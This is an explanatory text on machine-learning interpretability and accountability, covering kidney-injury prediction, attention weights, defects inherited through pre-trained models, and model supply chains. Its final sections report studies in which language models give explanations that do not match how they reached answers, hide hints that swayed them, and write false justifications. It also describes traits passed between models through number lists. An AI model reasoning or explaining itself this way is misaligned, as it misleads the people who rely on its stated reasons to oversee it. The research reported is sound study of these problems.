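In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, published a recurrent network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its researchers used the records of 703,782 adult patients from 172 inpatient and 1,062 outpatient sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They divided each day into four six-hour blocks and added a fifth for events with no recorded time. One part of the model compresses the entries in each block into a shorter list of numbers. A recurrent highway network, a relative of the LSTM that also uses gates, then updates its state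 and produces a new estimate of the patient's risk.

The model gave timely warning of 55.8 percent of all episodes of kidney injury in hospital, and 90.2 percent of those severe enough that the patient later needed dialysis. At this setting it produced two false alerts for every true one. But 49 percent of the false alerts concerned patients who did have an episode during the same admission, and many of these alerts just came too early or too late.

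About 94 percent of the patients were men. Cao (2024) notes in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* that the network caught 56.0 percent of episodes in men but only 44.8 percent in women. Training on so few women might have caused the gap, in which case more data from women should close it.

### A test on other patients

Cao and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in work first published in 2022. DeepMind had not released its model, so they had to rebuild it. Because the VA's computing platform lacked the graphics processors that deep learning needs, they rebuilt one of the simpler models that DeepMind had used for comparison, a set of boosted decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The results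 below therefore come from this simpler model, which was trained on similar records for the same task as the recurrent network.

The team trained the trees on VA patients and tested them on other VA patients and on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, half of whom are women. For kidney injury of any severity, the AUC (the measure of ranking accuracy used for the X-ray networks) was 0.820 at the VA and 0.847 at Michigan. DeepMind had reported 0.889 for its own trees and 0.921 for the recurrent network. Across individual VA hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.615 to 0.985, though some of that spread is probably due to chance.

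At Michigan, the model ranked women about as well as men for injury of any severity. The gap between the sexes appeared in severe cases, where creatinine at least triples or reaches a very high level. The researchers then continued training the model on Michigan patients, which added 10 trees to the original 160 for each outcome.

| AUC for severe kidney injury | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, VA patients | 0.711 | 0.839 |
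| Original model, Michigan patients | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Extended model, Michigan patients | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Extended model, VA patients | 0.691 | 0.828 |

The extra training halved the gap at Michigan but did not improve predictions for women at the VA. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao said that this somewhat surprised the team. One possible explanation was that women at the VA differ from those at Michigan. Fewer of them have heart failure, for example. To test this, the researchers drew a sample of Michigan women who matched the VA women in average age and in rates of kidney disease, heart failure and white ethnicity. The extended model scored 0.856 on them, almost the same as for Michigan women in general. Cao suspects that the VA treats or monitors women differently in some way that affects the records.

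Cao also writes that the extra training widened the gap at the VA. But the gap grew by about one point, and the uncertainty in the women's score is about six points either way, because only 94 women in the entire VA collection developed severe injury during their stay. The evidence that the gap persisted is much stronger than the evidence that it grew. The researchers had full access to the model and the records but could not establish why the model did worse for these women.

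### What the doctor can check

Along with an alarm, DeepMind's predictor gives a measure of confidence, a list of the entries in the patient's record that mattered most, and a forecast of the patient's blood tests. The forecast may be the most useful to a doctor, who can check it against the next day's test.

The list needs careful reading because an entry's effect on the score is different from its effect on the kidneys. The researchers studied the importance of entries by hiding them, as in the patch tests on X-rays. In the toy network, this would put the latest creatinine test at the top and the drug at the bottom. But the doctor can already see the creatinine result, and the drug is the only item on the list that she could stop.

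Cao gives an example from DeepMind's study, where one of the top features was a billing code for kidney cancer, possibly because patients with that code were about to have a kidney removed. If so, the alert would be correct and the listed reason genuine, but the surgeon would learn nothing from it.

A doctor who receives an alert can repeat the blood test, review the patient's drugs and look for dehydration, but she can't check why the system assigned this much risk to this combination of entries. When the system misses a case, she has even less information, because no alert appears and she has no reason to open the list.

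The VA had not put DeepMind's model into use, according to Cao, so nobody has had to answer for a case it missed. If a hospital adopted it and a woman lost her kidney function without any alert, her doctor would probably have to explain what he made of the record himself. He might have missed the signs even without the software. *Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* reports that a recurrent network scored an AUC of 0.901 on patients recovering from heart and chest surgery, while experienced clinicians scored 0.745. The clinicians systematically underestimated the risk.

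The hospital would also have to answer questions that don't require tracing the network's calculation. An inquiry could ask who chose the level of risk at which the alarm goes off, and why, since a lower level would catch more episodes but produce more false alerts. It could also ask whether the hospital knew that the system caught fewer episodes in women, and whether the hospital tested the system on its own patients before using it. DeepMind would have to explain its training data. The woman could get good answers to all these questions and still not know why the alarm didn't go off in her case.

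### Cells with a readable job

Researchers have tried to find out what the numbers inside recurrent networks represent. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character of a text, using *War and Peace* in one experiment and the source code of the Linux operating system in another. They then coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell at that point.

Some cells had an obvious function. One started high at the beginning of each line and declined with every character until the next line break, so it tracked line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the networks trained on code, cells responded to comments, to the brackets after an "if", or to the depth of indentation. The quotation cell worked over stretches of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100, so the network had learned a rule that held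 over longer spans than those used in training.

This is good evidence that a recurrent network can store a piece of information in one readable place, but it is less help in understanding the rest of the network. The best models had several hundred cells, and the paper displays only a few. The researchers also said they struggled to explain why the gates in the first layer behaved so differently from the others. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) also calls such gate statistics hard to interpret. Text is a favourable case because anybody can see where a quotation begins and ends, whereas a cell that tracked some mixture of blood pressure, age and antibiotics would look like noise on a printout.

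### The dispute over attention weights

Another approach is to build a readable part into the network. An attention layer keeps the hidden state from every step instead of only the last one, gives each state a weight, and bases the decision on the weighted sum. The weights are positive and sum to 1. If a network classifies a film review as negative and puts most of its weight on the word "waste", a reader might conclude that "waste" was the reason.

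Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that conclusion. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Most of their tests used LSTMs that read a text in both directions, and the texts included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries.

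The weights agreed only modestly with the other measures. The researchers ranked the words in each text by attention and again by slope, the quantity behind the saliency maps described earlier, and compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. On discharge summaries, the recurrent networks averaged between 0.38 and 0.47, while a simpler network that processed each word separately scored 0.68 to 0.81. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports similarly modest agreement for recurrent networks. The recurrence is probably the reason. When the network reaches "waste", the hidden state at that position contains traces of the whole review, so a weight on that state isn't really a weight on the word.

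Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. For one negative review, shuffling them at random typically moved the output by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output, and often found them. In the same review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the verdict.

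An example shows how this can happen. Suppose three hidden states would give scores of 2, 1 and 3 on their own. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 make the first state seem decisive and produce a total of 1.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 give the first state no weight but produce the same total, 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. For these, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

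Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the altered weights were artificial. A network's attention weights come from a component trained with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and invented new weights for each text separately. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights would be expected to produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

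They supported this with experiments. When they forced the network to weight all words equally, it classified news articles almost as well as before, so those articles were a poor test of attention. On the tasks where attention did help, they gave the network's weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. The F1 scores below combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that are flagged.

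| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

To answer the charge of artificiality, they trained the adversarial network in the last row, a complete network that made the same predictions as the original while distributing its attention as differently as possible. Its attention weights were mostly poor guides for the simple model, but on summaries of anaemia patients they worked as well as the original weights.

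But with a milder setting, the adversarial network classified the diabetes summaries as accurately as the original (both 0.775) and still had clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should trouble anyone who wants the one true account of how a network reached its output. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, and think attention may still provide the first kind.

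This concession matters more to a patient or a court than the rest of the reply does. The experiment with the simple model shows that attention tends to give more weight to words that are useful for the task. It doesn't show whether the network relied on those words in a particular patient's notes, which a doctor would need to know to defend a decision.

Later work has narrowed both claims. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so attention may be harder to manipulate when the output is more complex than yes or no. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned small networks with a single attention layer, whereas a transformer has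 many. People still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so for legal cases. As a precaution, the researchers delete the sentences with the most attention and check whether the prediction changes.

### Recurrent designs today

Transformers have displaced LSTMs in most language work, largely because they can process all the words of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to finish each step before starting the next. Recurrence has come back in another form, the state-space model, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known. Its central update is roughly

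h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where A_t depends on the input and works much like a forget gate. No nonlinear function surrounds the state, and this lets the training run in parallel. The state also stays the same size however long the text becomes, which saves memory. Many developers now combine the two designs. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in 2025, include hybrids with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer.

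The simpler update makes a single layer easier to trace than an LSTM. Once the input has fixed the values of A and B, anyone can multiply them to calculate exactly how much the first word contributed to the hundredth state, as with the 0.125 in the toy network. The result resembles a map of attention weights and has the same weakness. A large model stacks dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so what the upper layers receive as "the first word" is already a mixture. Researchers have adapted some tools from transformers with reasonable success, such as reading a provisional prediction from the middle layers. None of these tools yet explains in general why such a model produces a particular output.

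Older recurrent networks are still competitive in hospitals. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a network, developed on the records of two Korean hospitals, that predicts kidney injury and also forecasts creatinine for the next 72 hours. According to *Machine learning for acute kidney injury*, it outperformed boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.88 internally and 0.84 in external validation. On intensive-care records, however, trees have beaten LSTMs. Choosing trees there would not reduce accuracy, but a doctor would still struggle to follow a score that sums the outputs of 160 trees.

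## Transfer learning: defects inherited from a pre-trained model

DeepMind trained its kidney predictor on the records of more than 700,000 patients, but a developer with only a few thousand examples usually starts from a network that somebody else has trained on a much larger collection. For image tasks, that collection has often been ImageNet, which holds about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the web. Features a network learns from these photographs, such as edges and textures, help it sort flowers or read scans, so the new task needs far fewer examples. The developer also inherits whatever else the network learned, including any defects.

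### What the new developer receives

A network of this kind has two parts:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

The feature extractor φ (phi), usually every layer except the last, turns the input x into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, g, turns the features into a decision. The new developer downloads φ and trains a new g to replace the old one. She can freeze φ and train only g on her data, or she can fine-tune the whole network, which also changes φ's weights from their downloaded values. The researchers who retrained only the last layer of a disease-detecting network to predict race had frozen φ.

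In the toy loan network, φ consists of the two hidden units. Unit A computes income minus debt, and unit B computes twice the debt minus income, with negative results set to zero. Suppose a car-finance firm takes over these units and freezes them. A customer who earns 50,000 and owes 20,000 produces A = 3 and B = 0, and so does one who earns 40,000 and owes 10,000. The firm's new output layer receives the same two numbers for both people, so it gives them the same score whatever weights it learns. If one of them is a much worse risk for a car loan, training the output layer on the firm's own records can't correct the mistake.

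The car-finance firm would also struggle to find out where the units came from. The network was already training-opaque to the bank's data scientists, but they could search the archive, or retrain the network without certain records and compare the results. The firm has only the finished weights. A weight of 1.045 could result from one large correction or from a thousand small ones in both directions, and many different archives would produce it.

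### A yellow square on some of the dogs

Even careful fine-tuning on clean data might not remove an inherited defect. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a simple linear classifier. Suppose one input is 1 when a picture contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise, and pre-training gave that input a weight of 2. Fine-tuning changes this weight in proportion to the error times the input. If none of the new pictures contains a yellow square, the input is always 0, so the weight stays at 2 however long the training lasts. If the model is later given a picture with a yellow square, the square will add 2 to the score.

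The same goes for any other pattern that the new data lacks, and there are many. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while one of the flower collections in the study has 2,040 training pictures. Fine-tuning a linear classifier on those pictures can change its weights in at most 2,040 independent directions, which leaves at least 148,488 directions unchanged. But a deep network isn't linear, and the same weights are used to detect many patterns, so training on flowers might disturb a yellow-square detector by accident.

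To find out, the researchers pasted a small yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures (10 percent of them, for example) and left the labels unchanged. They trained one convolutional network on this altered set and another on the original, then adapted both to a range of new tasks whose training pictures contained no squares. Finally, they took test pictures that an adapted network classified correctly, added the square, and counted how often the answer became wrong. The clean network served as a baseline, because a pasted square can cause some errors in any network.

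With φ frozen, the networks that had seen the square during pre-training failed more often across the new tasks than those that had not. Full fine-tuning reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the network's design. In tests of other convolutional designs on one task, full fine-tuning seemed to make the networks fairly robust to the square, while freezing φ did not.

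Pasting the square onto more dogs made the original network more sensitive to it. But the adapted networks' sensitivity didn't follow this trend, and a few altered pictures were enough to cause the problem. A supplier's test of its own model may therefore be a poor guide to how much of a defect its customers inherit.

As a remedy, they pasted squares at random onto the new training pictures, equally often in every class, so that the square no longer predicted the class. They also tested two defects closer to real life. In one, the pre-training pictures showed dogs with people but cats without them. In the other, the network learned to tell old faces from young ones using pictures of 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women, and it came to associate being male with being old.

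| Defect in pre-training | New training data | φ frozen | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares at random in every class | Partly persists | Removed |
| Dogs appear with people | Dogs and cats, no people | Persists | Persists |
| Men mostly old, women mostly young | Women only, half of them old | Persists | Persists |
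| Men mostly old, women mostly young | Equal numbers of old and young, men and women | Persists | Persists |

The last row is the most worrying. Even if a developer collected a perfectly balanced set of faces and retrained every layer, which is roughly all a regulator could ask, her network would still rely on sex more than one pre-trained on balanced data. The researchers were able to reduce the effect of the yellow square, but only because they knew it was there.

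### Stereotypes in models people actually download

Salman and colleagues created these defects deliberately. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) looked for existing ones in two public image models, OpenAI's iGPT and Google's SimCLRv2. Both had learned from ImageNet pictures without their human-assigned labels.

The method adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people associate, say, men with careers. φ turns every picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the pictures are to the model, and it is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The researchers scored each picture of a man by taking its average similarity to career scenes and subtracting its average similarity to family scenes. They scored pictures of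 women the same way, then divided the difference between the two groups' average scores by the spread of all the scores. The result was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2, where 0.5 conventionally counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. Both models also associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons.

In 8 of 15 such tests, at least one model showed the same bias as people do. Some of this evidence is weak. The weapon tests used six pictures of each group, and Steed and Caliskan counted results as significant even if chance would produce them up to one time in ten. Across 30 tests (15 for each model), chance would be expected to produce about three such results. They found 13, which is too many to dismiss, though any one of the weaker results could be due to chance. Their general test of Black and white faces against pleasant and unpleasant pictures found no significant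 bias.

In a small demonstration with five faces of each sex, iGPT also completed portraits of invented people that had been cropped below the neck. Of the completions for women, 52.5 percent showed a bikini or low-cut top. For men, 42.5 percent showed a suit or other working clothes, and 7.5 percent a bare chest or low-cut top.

All this concerns φ. Whether a firm that screened job applicants with such a model would turn down more women depends on the firm's own final layer and data. But the experiment with old and young faces gives reason to doubt that balanced data alone would prevent it.

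### A preference passed on through numbers

A model can also acquire a trait from another model without copying its weights. Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, produced. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, and called the effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard subliminal learning experiment. They told a language model, in hidden instructions, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything except numbers and separators, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the copy about its favourite animal. In one setting, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4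 percent when wolves were the chosen animal.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. In a simplified model with one adjustable weight, w, one output, 2 × w, influences which numbers the model writes, and another, 1 × w, influences how strongly it favours wolves. Both models start with w = 1. Training the teacher to favour wolves raises its w to 1.2, which also moves its number output from 2 to 2.4. The student then learns to match 2.4. Its error is −0.4 and the slope is −0.4 × 2 = −0.8, so a step size of 0.1 raises its w to 1.08. Its wolf output also rises from 1 to 1.08, although no wolf appeared in the training data.

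A student with different starting weights might compute its wolf output as −1 × w. Learning the same numbers raises its w just as much, but lowers its wolf output from −1 to −1.08. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding of no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Newer work has found that teacher and student don't strictly need to start from the same model, though in the setting tested, transfer was usually weak when they didn't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small language models and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different starting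 weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19 percent, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. When the student learned from the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities instead of its number lists, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

How much this matters in practice is still unclear. Nief and colleagues found that the effect mostly vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full retraining, in a model of 160 million parameters. Their tests covered harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours.

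A developer who downloads φ can at least record which model it came from, but in subliminal learning the developer may receive only a file of numbers, not know that a model wrote them, and be unable to tell by reading the file. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in such files with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In one family of models, this kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so much of the signal was that some numbers came up more often than usual. In another family, it kept only 5 to 36 percent.

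If the training data has been kept, an investigator with the right tools may learn more from it than someone who only reads it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher model's hidden instructions from the data, even when the data barely changed the student model.

### Model family trees

Many developers share their models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, where a model's page can name the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used this information to draw family trees for a collection of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Anyone who finds a defect in a fifth-generation model may have to question four earlier developers, some of them hobbyists.

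The main source for such an inquiry is the model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's uses, performance and risks. About 67 percent of the models had one. Cards were nearly always present in the family trees, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card isn't necessarily bad, since it may refer readers to the parent's, but only the later developer knows what she changed, and a template will not record those changes.

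Licences also differed between parent and child models in 14.98 percent of 320,065 links (about 48,000), and most changes were from restrictive commercial terms to more permissive ones. The licence of Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Derived models that no longer carried this licence were most often released under Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these terms. Some of these changes may breach the original agreement. A company using a derived model can also read its licence without learning that the original developer prohibited the company's intended use.

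These figures cover only the links that developers chose to record. Nobody can count the models whose makers never mentioned a parent.

### How far each party can see

Hugging Face lets people download a model's weights, but many companies rent a model that stays on the supplier's computers. They send it data and get back an answer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how such services link up, so that one firm's output becomes another's input. This adds to the old problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one can pick out who is responsible.

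They introduce the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but often nobody further away. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was trained, which the customer doesn't know, and what it is used for, which the supplier doesn't know for all its customers. In many cases, therefore, no one can carry out the assessment.

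Contracts tend to place the burden on the party least able to inspect the model. Suppliers' standard terms disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use the service, and reserve the right to change or withdraw it. Under EU data protection law, a lender that rents a scoring model is probably the "controller", with the main legal duties, while the supplier usually presents itself as a "processor" that only follows instructions. Yet the supplier designed the model, and the lender can't look inside it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that courts look at who actually has control, whatever the contract says, but someone has to bring a case first.

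A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, concludes from their paper that often no single party can legitimately be held to account. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, describe the same difficulty as a choice between the official who relied on a system, the agency that deployed it and the vendor that built it.

An ombudsman can still summon the finance firm over a refused car loan, because the firm chose the component and made the decision. The firm can explain its final layer and its own records. It can also say what it asked the supplier and how it tested φ before relying on it. An admission that it did neither would also be informative. To learn why φ treats two customers alike, the ombudsman would need power over the bank that trained it, and perhaps over firms further up the chain. Cobbe and colleagues want the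 law to hold each party accountable for the part it controls. They suggest that tracking data as it moves between firms would help, but admit that the horizon is hard to overcome.

### The same error in many places

A defect in a shared component can also appear in many systems at once. Salman and colleagues showed this in their last experiment, using a bias that nobody had planted. ImageNet has a "chainlink fence" category, and networks trained on ImageNet react strongly to any chain-like pattern. The researchers laid such a pattern over test pictures from five other collections, including birds, flowers, food and indoor and outdoor scenes. On all five, networks built on the ImageNet model skewed heavily towards particular categories, while networks trained from scratch on the same collections were unaffected. Five developers working on unrelated tasks could therefore have shipped products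 that failed on the same photographs, without knowing about one another.

Cobbe and colleagues describe the same problem in commercial services. If a rented face-recognition model performs poorly on some groups of people, every application that uses it inherits the weakness, and its customers may notice only when something goes visibly wrong.

For the person affected, overlap between different systems' errors can matter more than each system's error rate. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If every error comes from one shared component, the chance is one in ten. Researchers call this effect "outcome homogenisation". Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who audits them one at a time would see no difference.

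Real lenders would fall somewhere in between, because each trains its final layer on its own records. The image experiments show that a shared φ can cause common failures, but they don't measure how often lenders, employers or insurers fail together. The overlap probably grows as firms converge on one design or buy from the same few suppliers, of which Cobbe and colleagues single out Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An applicant refused by all five lenders can complain about each of them, but each could honestly explain its own final layer and refer her other questions to the same supplier, a company she has never dealt with.

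## Language models asked to explain their own answers

A lender that rents a language model can ask it why it recommended refusing a loan and get a fluent paragraph in seconds. None of the systems described so far allows this. The pneumonia network, for example, produced only a score. Researchers have tested whether such paragraphs describe the calculation that led to the answer, and often they don't.

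### How a transformer produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Some of these, called attention layers, move information between positions in the text. They use weights like those in the dispute over film reviews, but a transformer has no running state to carry forward. The other layers process the list at each position separately, much as the hidden units in the toy loan network process one applicant.

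After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, s, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

Suppose the text so far is "The bank refused because her debts were too", and only three tokens are possible: "high" with a score of 3, "large" with 2 and "old" with 0. The formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats this for the next token.

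Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of writing, which includes many explanations by people, from school textbooks to letters about loans. They then train it further to behave as an assistant. When somebody asks the model to explain an answer, the question becomes part of the text and the model continues from there. No separate component inspects the earlier calculation and reports on it. But attention layers can draw on the internal activity at earlier positions, including the position where the model produced its answer. An explanation could therefore in principle reflect how the model reached the answer, but only an experiment can settle whether it does.

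### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the researchers' employer, the AI company Anthropic. They asked it to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

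Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other handled only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results gave 95.

The rough path doesn't need to be very accurate. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough path narrows the answer to between 87 and 96, a last digit of 5 means the answer is 95. Neither path involves carrying a 1.

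These paths are hard to find because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with 30 million replacement units called features, to imitate the layers that process each position. Few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. For a given question, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer. They then dropped the weak influences and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the main steps.

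Researchers worked out what the arithmetic features did by running all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and recording when each feature was active. A feature that responded whenever one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and at no other time, would be active for 200 of the sums.

This feature also turned up in texts with no visible sum. One was a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It correctly predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The researchers then replaced the "6 plus 9" feature in the original model with the "9 plus 9" feature. The prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is much better evidence than the diagram alone, which comes from the imitation network.

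Finally, the researchers traced the answer 95 in the conversation where the model explained its answer, and found the same features as before. The model had used the parallel paths to get the answer and then described the schoolbook method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition to training. Training adjusted the model's weights until its sums came out right, and the parallel paths happened to work. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, which describe carrying. Nothing in this process rewards the model for making its explanation match its method. People also sincerely give reasons that did not cause their choices, which psychologists call confabulation.

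The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they published the successes. The imitation network also misses part of the original calculation, so the model could have done some carrying there. Even if it did, its explanation would still have left out the rough estimate. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar division of labour in a model's addition module. The module solves several small problems at once, each on a circle where the numbers wrap around as on a clock. For 6 + 8, it separately calculates the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Those three circles determine only the last digit, so other circles have to supply the size of the answer.

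When a model explains a sum with a method it didn't use, the mismatch is harmless, because anyone can work through the schoolbook method and confirm that the answer, 95, is right. A loan refusal can't be proved correct in this way. If the model's stated reason isn't the one that produced the refusal, checking that reason doesn't show whether the refusal was sound.

A model's explanation can also match the process that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that her condition pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model had written the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about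 loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. It would help a doctor to know that the explanation was accurate, but she couldn't have learned this from the explanation itself, which would have read the same if it were inaccurate.

### Reasoning written before the answer

In the addition example, the model explained its answer after giving it. Many models now write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is more likely to explain the answer faithfully, because each written step becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer.

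Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal steps. It did when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the model reached the correct value whatever answer the user suggested. The researchers also gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one version, the user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to end at the new one.

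Tracing every answer in this way would be impractical, so most researchers use a test that takes less work, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added something to a question that might push a model towards a particular answer, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the position of the correct answers to earlier examples. They then looked for cases where the answer changed and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the cause. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these additions systematically influenced the answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

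In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026).

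Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used a language model to judge whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. By this measure, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models. Model size made little difference.

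A second method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words such as "professor" and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to the judge | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
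| A label attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the second row, the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge did not think the argument relied on the professor's opinion. The model had given a different answer when the professor was not mentioned, which suggests that the opinion influenced its answer. But a person who read the reasoning might well conclude that the model had noted the opinion and then reached the same answer independently.

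These rates depend heavily on the details of the test, so no single figure can be taken as the honesty rate of language models. Young's judge put DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate at 74.8 percent, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a more generous definition of disclosure account for the difference.

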